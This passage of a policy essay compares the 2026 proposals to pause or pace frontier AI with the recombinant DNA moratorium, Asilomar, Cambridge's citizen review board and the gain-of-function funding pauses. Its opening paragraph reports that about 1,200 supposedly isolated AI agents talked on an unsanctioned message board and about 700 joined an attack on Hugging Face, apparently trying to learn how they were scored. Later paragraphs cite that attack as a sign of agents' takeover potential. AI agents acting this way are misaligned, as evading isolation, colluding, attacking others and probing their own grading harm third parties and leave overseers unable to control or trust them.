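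The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. METR, which investigated it, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. On 26 August, OpenAI reported that it had since paused reinforcement-learning training and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold (The Rundown AI, 2026). But OpenAI's safety framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protections.

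This was a real pause, but one company had imposed it on itself and could end it at any time. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, about a week after news of the break-in. It opened with 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later reached 1,386. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In an early count, the three largest groups of signatories were 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, together about 4 percent of those companies' staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces these figures and notes that a much higher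 share of the best-known employees signed.

The letter could attract this range of signers because it asked only for tools, and people could sign without agreeing on whether anyone should use them. One OpenAI employee who signed, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban". Another, who uses the name viemccoy, promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is as ambiguous as possible, but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and correct.

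In September the requests became more specific. On the 3rd, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California, the lead sponsors of their states' frontier AI laws, called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. They wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. The legislators could have proposed a compulsory limit, but they asked for a voluntary one because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

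Three days later Pachocki of OpenAI published an essay arguing that developers should continue to scale up only if they can show that their systems remain safe. He did not announce an immediate slowdown, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026). On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out the company's official position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He called for compulsory federal safety rules for the few companies at the frontier, and international standards for "when and how development should slow or stop". He also promised that OpenAI would stop work on any system it could not make safe enough.

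Amodei published the most detailed plan a few days later. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet. His plan has three parts:

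- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competition law makes some of this coordination difficult.
- The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

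Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to ABC News, Altman similarly said that progress would continue to be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Neither specified a rate, so even a company that accepted the principle would not know how much to slow down.

### How governments answered in 2026

The Trump administration rejected the idea before Amodei's essay appeared. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that on 14 September Trump called the prospect of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and that Speaker Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting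 until after the November elections.

Trump later went from denying AI's dangers to accepting some of them, but his policy changed less. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and in October he set up the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", but accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). None of these statements suggests that he would accept a pause.

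Von der Leyen took the companies' side in her annual speech on 16 September. She warned about self-improving models and announced plans to bring leading American AI companies together to discuss the risks. She also wanted to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models and verifying commitments, according to *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed her directness, but said Brussels still had no answer if a developer could not show that a system remained under human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "being copied almost wholesale".

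Other international leaders joined in. On 14 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote to governments and AI companies about the technology's "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). A week later, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Aguirre, whose institute published the 2023 letter, welcomed these statements but wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

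### Demands for an actual halt

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already decided to put a stop into law. Sanders's office announced a forthcoming Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in a press release of 3 September, and the two unveiled it on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had working rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

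The bill sets a clearer condition for ending its pause than the 2023 letter did, because a named agency would have to finish a defined task before development resumed. The scope of the pause is less clear, because the sponsors define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models on sale in 2026 already match skilled people at many tasks, so the bill, read strictly, might ban products that millions of people use. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and hoped that AI would bring medical breakthroughs.

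The bill's reception shows that a wide gap remained between concern about AI and support for a halt. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, gave the sponsors credit but favoured "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

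On 29 September civil society groups called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the size of the coalition in its title. The full statement appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), from a Nigerian press-freedom group that signed it. The signatories want the moratorium to last until governments have met five conditions:

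- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, including the means to contain them and shut them down.
- Companies disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies have a legal duty to prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and executives can be personally liable.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control.
- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

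This demand is much larger than the one in 2023. The moratorium covers selling existing models as well as training new ones, and the first condition alone requires internationally agreed standards, which could take years. The signatories mention extinction alongside fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs, so the 2023 dispute between people worried about future AI and people worried about present harms did not stop these groups from supporting a halt.

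On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Unlike a minister, a judge cannot ignore the request, but the judge will decide whether the companies broke the law, not whether a pause would be good policy. If the warnings help the plaintiffs, lawyers at other companies may advise their executives to stop giving them.

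### Testing the explanations

If *who asked* explains the difference, we would expect officials to defer to developers more than to outsiders. Von der Leyen did so openly, saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." Sanders, the civil society groups and the plaintiffs in San Francisco also used developers' warnings to support much stronger demands. The same pattern appeared in 2023. That May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Von der Leyen repeated it in her speech that September, although she had not taken up the call for a pause.

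The content of the requests might explain the same events. The May 2023 statement asked for nothing specific, and the July 2026 letter asked only for tools. If content matters most, we would expect politicians to resist a halt even when they accept the danger, and most did. Separating the two explanations would require cases in which different people make the same request.

| Who asked | For a halt | For something milder |
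|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | None of the calls described here | Extinction statement, 2023; *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
| Others | Future of Life Institute, 2023; civil society groups and the Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | State legislators' pacing framework, 2026 |

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have never jointly asked governments to stop all frontier training at once. If they did, the response would show how much developers' authority matters. The closest case is Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter while he was setting up his own AI company, xAI. Most officials were unmoved, but his case is a weaker test because he had no leading model to give up.

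If *new incidents* explain the different reception, attitudes should have changed suddenly after July 2026, and people should cite the break-in as their reason. Many did cite it. Hawley and Blumenthal, who had questioned Altman about the pause in 2023, wrote to congressional leaders that the recent attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. But they were asking for a vote on a 2025 bill to create a federal programme for testing AI systems. The break-in made that bill more urgent but did not lead them to support a pause. It also came too late to explain what Hassabis said in January and Amodei in February.

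If *greater capability* explains the difference, opinion should have changed more slowly, starting with people who know the models well. Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In September, OpenAI endorsed some Californian bills it had not previously supported, citing the recent jump in capabilities. This explanation fits the developers' change of mind very well. But Amodei is unfair to the 2023 signatories. They also wanted time for regulators and for shared safety rules, and governments could have used that time whatever the models could do.

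Von der Leyen and Trump reacted very differently to the same news. Commercial interests help explain the difference, while incidents and capability cannot. On the day she called for pacing, von der Leyen said Europe did not need to develop frontier AI to benefit most from it. Europe would lose relatively little from a slowdown, whereas Trump saw an American lead that he wanted to keep.

It is harder to tell whether the companies were acting in their own interest. If they wanted pacing for profit, they would be expected to accept limits only when their rivals did too, and that is mostly what they did. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Amodei also presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But OpenAI stopped valuable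 training before its rivals had agreed to anything, and some of Anthropic's investors reportedly wanted Amodei to talk less about danger. A company that feared a catastrophe would also want its rivals to slow down, so insisting that they do so is weak evidence of a profit motive.

AI's greater capability was probably the main reason the developers changed their views, and the break-in made those views urgent. The developers then won over politicians mainly because their request was mild. Officials who had to respond to an actual halt in 2026 gave much the same answer as Blumenthal had in 2023, that rivals would not stop.

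### Speeches, bills and the five checks

A leader can endorse pacing in a speech without deciding anything. Guterres cannot order a state to slow down. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States has a veto, and Trump had rejected any international scheme the day before Altman and Amodei spoke to the Council. The Commission can propose laws, but von der Leyen announced a plan for a discussion with the companies.

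The five checks for a serious hearing therefore give a less dramatic picture of 2026 than the speeches do.

| Check | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An official document names the option | Yes, in the Senate hearings | Yes, including a bill to impose a pause |
| Officials commission evidence on it | British papers for Bletchley mainly covered risks and company safety practices | Private researchers and companies produced the detailed work described earlier |
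| Advocates can present it | Yes, to senators | Yes for pacing, at the Security Council; a senator is promoting the pause |
| The body can recommend it | Congress could; Bletchley depended on agreement among 28 countries and the EU | Congress can; a Security Council decision would need American consent |
| Decision-makers publish their reasons | Brief remarks by individuals; British reasons for not legislating yet | Brief remarks by Bessent, Johnson and Trump |

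The clearest improvement was in how the proposals reached Congress. In 2023 senators asked about a pause that outsiders had proposed, while in 2026 two members of Congress offered a text that their colleagues could amend or vote on. The reasons given for refusing hardly improved. Bessent gave his in a few short sentences, which do not address a pause that would depend on China stopping too.

Pacing has less support in legislation. The bills that had bipartisan support in September would require testing, a human-operated "kill switch" or broader safety rules. Some could help officials slow AI development later, but none is mainly a limit on its speed. After the midterm elections, AI safety bills were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). By then, Sanders had called AI a national emergency and was again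 urging Congress to pause advanced development. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

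## How the recombinant DNA moratorium was decided and ended

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining DNA from different sources, such as a virus and a bacterium. If they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it every time it divides. In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to stop some of this work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and it was "universally observed". Biologists ended it themselves after about seven months, at a meeting in California, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, reopened the question in 1976.

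### How scientists came to stop

Concern about recombinant DNA began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing in 1971. He planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes these events in detail. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981. He issued the rules that replaced the moratorium, so he had a stake in how people judged it.

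In June 1973, scientists at a research conference in New Hampshire heard about a much easier way to splice DNA. Two of them asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards, which took about half an hour on the last morning. Singer and Söll (1973) then wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences that some hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public". They asked for a study committee rather than a halt, and the committee could recommend "specific actions or guidelines should that seem necessary".

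The Academy asked Berg to lead it. He picked six colleagues and met them for a single day in April 1974. As Berg remembered it, one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Their letter came out in July, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

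- making new plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another) that might spread antibiotic resistance or toxin production to bacteria without those traits;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

They also urged scientists to think carefully before splicing animal DNA into bacteria, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting to be held early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

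Biologists could easily tell whether the Berg letter covered their work, unlike AI developers faced with the 2023 request to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4". The signers were less exact about when the pause should end. They wanted the work to wait until scientists had evaluated the hazards better "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". The second condition meant that biologists could resume without knowing how dangerous the molecules were, provided they could keep them in the laboratory.

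The original seven mostly worked on viruses. Stanley Cohen, who worked on plasmids at Stanford, feared that they would restrict his field without consulting anyone in it, and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then invited him and three others to sign. The eleven signers therefore included Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed a leading splicing method together and stood to lose more from a halt than almost anyone.

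Officials soon supported the scientists. France's research funding agency, for example, reviewed its grants that summer and imposed a similar moratorium on the researchers it paid.

### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg drew up the final invitation list of about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all leading molecular biologists. Four lawyers spoke, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, a virologist on the organising committee, told the participants that if they could not agree, they had no one else to turn to.

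Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked the members of one drafting panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that can cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad", because they were judging the risk of infection but few had ever dealt with an infection.

On the third morning the organisers handed out an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The signers, mostly bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, argued that their profession could not wisely regulate this work alone. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the meeting. Berg had invited Jonathan Beckwith, one of the group's best-known members, but Beckwith did not come.

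The organisers also kept weapons and wider ethical questions off the programme. One of the four non-scientists at the meeting says in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that it succeeded because the organisers had limited its questions to safety. This view has some merit, since 150 people could hardly have settled in three and a half days whether anyone should ever alter human genes, and an international ban on biological weapons was about to take effect. But the Soviet Union, which sent five scientists to Asilomar, was already starting a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make such weapons. The moratorium ended without the people who understood the technique best publicly discussing that danger.

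The question changed slightly between drafts of the final statement. In what looks like an earlier version of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organisers asked whether the pause should end and, if so, "whether there are ways" to do the work with minimal risk. In the published text, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) asked "how" to do it and replaced "utmost caution" with "considerable caution". These edits are small, and both versions begin by asking whether the pause should end.

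The participants spent very little time on whether to end the pause. On the last morning, the British biologist Sydney Brenner proposed a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone raised a hand. Nobody moved to continue the pause, and anyone who wanted the safeguards had to accept the resumption with them. Most of the argument that morning was about which experiments needed which precautions. When Berg called for a vote on the whole statement, shortly before lunch, Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter calling for the moratorium. Watson had already demanded that the moratorium end without the detailed restrictions that the panel on plasmids wanted.

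Because the pause would continue unless participants agreed to end it, those who wanted to resume needed the consent of their more cautious colleagues, and they accepted four levels of containment. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they had to work behind air locks and shower on leaving. Experiments with a moderate or high risk also required biological containment, the use of bacteria or viruses that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues still wanted scientists to defer three kinds of experiment: copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of anything that might make a harmful product. They added that the standards should be strictest at the start and change as people learned more about the risks.

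The next day the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories the NIH funded. The committee then wrote several drafts of permanent rules. Most people who wrote in about the July 1975 draft thought it too lax, and in February 1976 Fredrickson held a public meeting where critics could speak. The NIH released its final guidelines on 23 June 1976. They banned the most dangerous experiments and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and three of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). The guidelines applied only to research the NIH paid for, so a company using its own money could ignore them.

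### Cambridge appoints its own board

On the day the NIH released the guidelines, residents packed Cambridge City Hall to argue about a special facility Harvard wanted to build for recombinant DNA work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted to stop it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, high-school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land is Your Land", and professors and deans from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then testified.

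After a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had chosen residents from different walks of life as members. Some people had wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others had wanted scientists, but he rejected that because scientists disagreed about the hazards and it would be "extremely difficult" to find any who knew the subject and had no fixed view.

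He named nine members, though later accounts count seven or eight. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a public health nurse, and an infectious disease doctor. Another member was Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University and later became one of Asilomar's main historians and critics.

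The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Sullivan let its members hire scientific consultants, with his approval, and request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees. They met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, with each side presenting its case, according to Cambridge Day. They heard about 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25.

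| | Asilomar | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the participants | Berg, a leading researcher in the field | The city manager |
| Who took part | About 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists | Residents with no part in the research |
| What they had to decide | Whether and how to resume deferred experiments | Whether P3 research might harm the city's health |
| Time | Three and a half days | About 100 hours over four months |
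| Outcome | Most work resumes, with containment | P3 work resumes, with extra rules |

In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended letting P3 research go ahead. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, thought the members had "exercised sober judgement", according to the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed.

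Vellucci still wanted a ban, but his proposal failed. On 7 February 1977 he joined the other eight councillors in passing the board's recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covers every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever pays for it. It adds several requirements to the NIH guidelines:

- Every P3 experiment must use host organisms that meet the EK2 standard, which requires scientists to weaken them so much that almost none could pass on the new DNA outside the laboratory.
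- Institutions must train all laboratory staff, look for escaped organisms in their workers' intestines as far as technology allows, and report unusual illnesses.
- Each institution's safety committee must include a technician and at least one outsider whom the city has approved.
- Nobody may do experiments that need stricter containment than P3 with EK2.

Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratory. If the NIH later lowered the containment level for an experiment, a new city committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.

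Time's 1977 article *Doomsday* called these standards "only slightly more strict" than the NIH's. That fairly describes the limits on laboratory work, but the ordinance also gave the city the power to stop it, whereas Asilomar's participants could only appeal to colleagues and the NIH could only withhold grants. The rules did not drive the industry away, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) contains a revised version of the ordinance, which still covers all use of recombinant DNA in the city.

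### Public members and looser rules

Congress debated bills to regulate the research nationally in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. In December 1978 Joseph Califano, the federal health secretary, enlarged the government's advisory committee to 25 members and added people, including Krimsky, who knew about law, ethics, public health and the environment. He also required every institution's safety committee to include outsiders, nearly two years after Cambridge had done so.

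The government first substantially relaxed the rules in the same month that the committee was enlarged. More relaxation followed, and by the early 1980s scientists could do most experiments under ordinary laboratory conditions. But in 1982 the enlarged committee rejected a proposal from Baltimore and a colleague to make the guidelines voluntary.

The case for easing the rules rested mainly on *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that scientists had been growing since the 1920s. Specialists in infectious disease who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that adding a piece of foreign DNA would not make it capable of causing an epidemic. Researchers also found signs that similar exchanges of DNA happen in nature. The NIH ran the kind of experiment that the Berg letter had asked scientists to defer. Its staff put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory,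 gave the bacteria to mice, and found them far less infectious than the virus. Those results appeared in 1979, after the rules had started to loosen.

Fredrickson points out that the moratorium deferred the experiments that would show whether the danger was real. This supports the objection that pausing a technology stops people from learning about it. But the biologists avoided this problem by containing the riskiest tests instead of banning them or leaving them unrestricted.

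### Did the caution work?

The participants can make a strong case for how they acted. They raised the alarm before anyone was hurt, stopped their own experiments when no law required it, and accepted rules that were strict at first and became milder as evidence came in. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Berg's 2008 claim that Asilomar allowed "geneticists to push research to its limits without endangering public health". The benefits of genetic engineering have been very large. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that anyone who uses insulin, which genetically engineered microbes now make, should be grateful for the technology and for Asilomar. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) similarly conclude that the early history of the NIH guidelines proves that scientists can regulate themselves effectively.

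None of the disasters feared at Asilomar has happened, but that is weak evidence for the participants' claim, because the precautions may have prevented them or they may never have been going to happen. Fredrickson thought it unfair to judge the meeting by either the absence of disasters or the later benefits, since nobody there could have foreseen them.

Compliance also became less strict once commercial rewards were in sight. In 1977 *Science* reported that researchers in San Francisco racing to copy the insulin gene had used a plasmid before the NIH certified it.

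Critics mostly object to who controlled the debate. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Krimsky criticises Berg's choice of participants, the unclear decision-making, the narrow limits the organisers set on discussion, and their handling of dissent. He suggests that the organisers could have asked health organisations for nominations, invited papers openly, and included groups concerned with the environment and workplace safety. He concedes that the scientists might then have lost control of the issues. They might also have failed to agree, in which case the moratorium would have either continued without an agreed ending or collapsed.

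In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright extends the criticism to the easing of the rules, arguing that scientists presented a narrow finding as a general one. The experts at Falmouth largely agreed that K-12 would not start an epidemic, but they were less sure about other hazards, such as harm to laboratory workers or the transfer of DNA to hardier bacteria. Wright thinks their agreement on epidemics became the public message because biologists wanted to head off legislation and companies wanted to use the technique. Her argument seriously challenges the claim that the rules were relaxed because of evidence alone. It does not show that relaxing them was a mistake, and four decades of experience since suggest that it mostly wasn't.

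The broadest criticism comes from Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the politics of science. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), he says he thinks Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. He accepts that self-governance can protect their autonomy for a while, but argues that in the long run it has led to "reactive distrust". The anger in Cambridge a year after Asilomar fits his argument, though some of it came from an old feud between Vellucci and Harvard.

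Cambridge is the best available test of whether scientists' control changed the result. Residents with no research to protect studied the question for much longer than the biologists at Asilomar had, and they reached nearly the same conclusion about safety. Krimsky himself joined the unanimous recommendation. This suggests that the biologists got the safety question roughly right, at least on the evidence available then. However, the board started from the NIH's guidelines, and Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research argued more smoothly.

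Sullivan had asked about public health, not about whether people should redesign living things or who might turn the technique into a weapon. The Cambridge board did not have to answer those wider questions, so the comparison provides no evidence about them. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that scientists at Asilomar focused "on the means, not the ends", which was largely true in Cambridge as well.

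### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025, about 300 people from 25 countries attended another meeting at Asilomar. The organisers invited social scientists, artists, Indigenous organisations and young researchers as well as biologists. They also put biological weapons and AI on the programme, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

Participants in this wider meeting wrote 27 "entreaties" rather than a common rule. They defined these as humble but urgent requests for engagement, and each needed the support of only 10 percent of participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the entreaties with the 1975 statement, in which scientists promised to restrain themselves. The NIH could turn a promise into a regulation, but signing a request does not bind the signers to anything. The blog welcomes the 2025 meeting's greater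 honesty about disagreement but warns that the meeting also spread responsibility very thinly.

Part of the difference is that the biologists in 1975 were discussing a few kinds of experiment, whereas the 2025 meeting had five broad themes. The research has also spread. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that in the 1970s "a very tiny number of people" did this work, so they could more or less keep it under control. He now thinks researchers alone should not decide how science moves forward, and he finds it hard to imagine another meeting like the original because the tools have become cheap and widely available.

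### What carries over to AI

The number of laboratories is less of an obstacle for AI than it might seem, because only a few companies can train frontier models. Their leaders could meet more easily than the biologists at Asilomar. But this applies only to training. A meeting of developers could not decide whether a school should use AI, just as Berg could not have decided for Cambridge.

It was also easier to trust biologists to keep their promise than it would be to trust AI companies. A scientist gets credit for a discovery only by publishing it, so anyone who broke the moratorium for fame would have had to reveal the violation. An AI company could profit from a model it had trained in secret, so a pause on AI would need a kind of inspection that the biologists mostly did without.

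Because the NIH already funded much of the research, it could make the Asilomar statement a condition of its grants within a day. Governments lack this leverage over AI companies, which raise most of their money from investors and customers. The Cambridge ordinance is a better model for AI because it applied to everyone in the city, regardless of who funded them.

The biggest difference between the recombinant DNA moratorium and the AI proposals is who asked for the halt. Cohen and Boyer signed the Berg letter, which stopped some of their own experiments. Most signatories of the 2023 AI letter were asking other people to stop, and the AI company employees who signed the 2026 letter wanted the means for a slowdown but did not promise one. An equivalent of the Berg letter would be a statement by the heads of the leading AI companies that named the training runs they had already paused and set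 a date for a meeting to decide what to do next.

They would also need a substitute for containment. The biologists could restart because they had air locks and weakened bacteria, which they could match to the estimated danger of each experiment. Anthropic borrowed this idea in 2023 for its AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. But a biologist usually knows which genes are going into a bacterium, while developers may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after training it.

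The Cambridge procedure would be much easier to copy, at least for decisions about using AI. A school board could stop the rollout of a classroom chatbot for six months and appoint a panel of residents with no stake in the product. The panel would need money for expert advice, the power to see the vendor's test results, and permission to recommend rejecting the chatbot permanently.

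## How the pause on gain-of-function research was decided and lifted

A gain-of-function experiment gives an organism a new trait or strengthens one it already has. Microbiologists do such experiments routinely, and most are harmless. The public dispute is about the few in which scientists might create a germ that could start a pandemic. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped some of this work in 2012, much as Paul Berg and his colleagues had stopped theirs in 1974. In 2014 the US government stopped funding a wider range of it and spent three years deciding what to do next. President Trump ordered another stop in 2025, and a ban on federal funding followed.

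### Two flu papers and a voluntary pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether journals should publish the work. In December the board advised the journals to leave out details that others could misuse. The next month Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments.

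The board's task concerned publication, so it did not decide whether anyone should do such experiments. In March 2012 it considered revised versions of both papers in a closed session and backed publishing them in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's (NSABB, 2012). One reason, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), was that the board had found legal and practical barriers to sharing a censored version.

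The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that researchers declared it over in January 2013, although those with American funding had to wait for new rules, which came out in February. Under these rules, officials would review certain H5N1 proposals before funding them. As at Asilomar, the scientists who had called the pause also decided when to end it.

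### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax. The agency also disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus. These incidents made officials doubt the safety assumptions behind their funding decisions, although none involved gain-of-function research.

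On 17 October 2014, the White House stopped new funding for some experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered work that scientists could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful in mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. The U.S. Government (2014) said the pause would last until it adopted a new policy. It hoped to complete the policy in less than a year, but doing so took 38 months.

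The government had to produce a new policy before funding could resume, which gave the pause a clearer end point than the one proposed in the 2023 AI letter. But any new policy, strict or lax, would meet that condition, so the end of the pause would not necessarily mean that the research had become safer.

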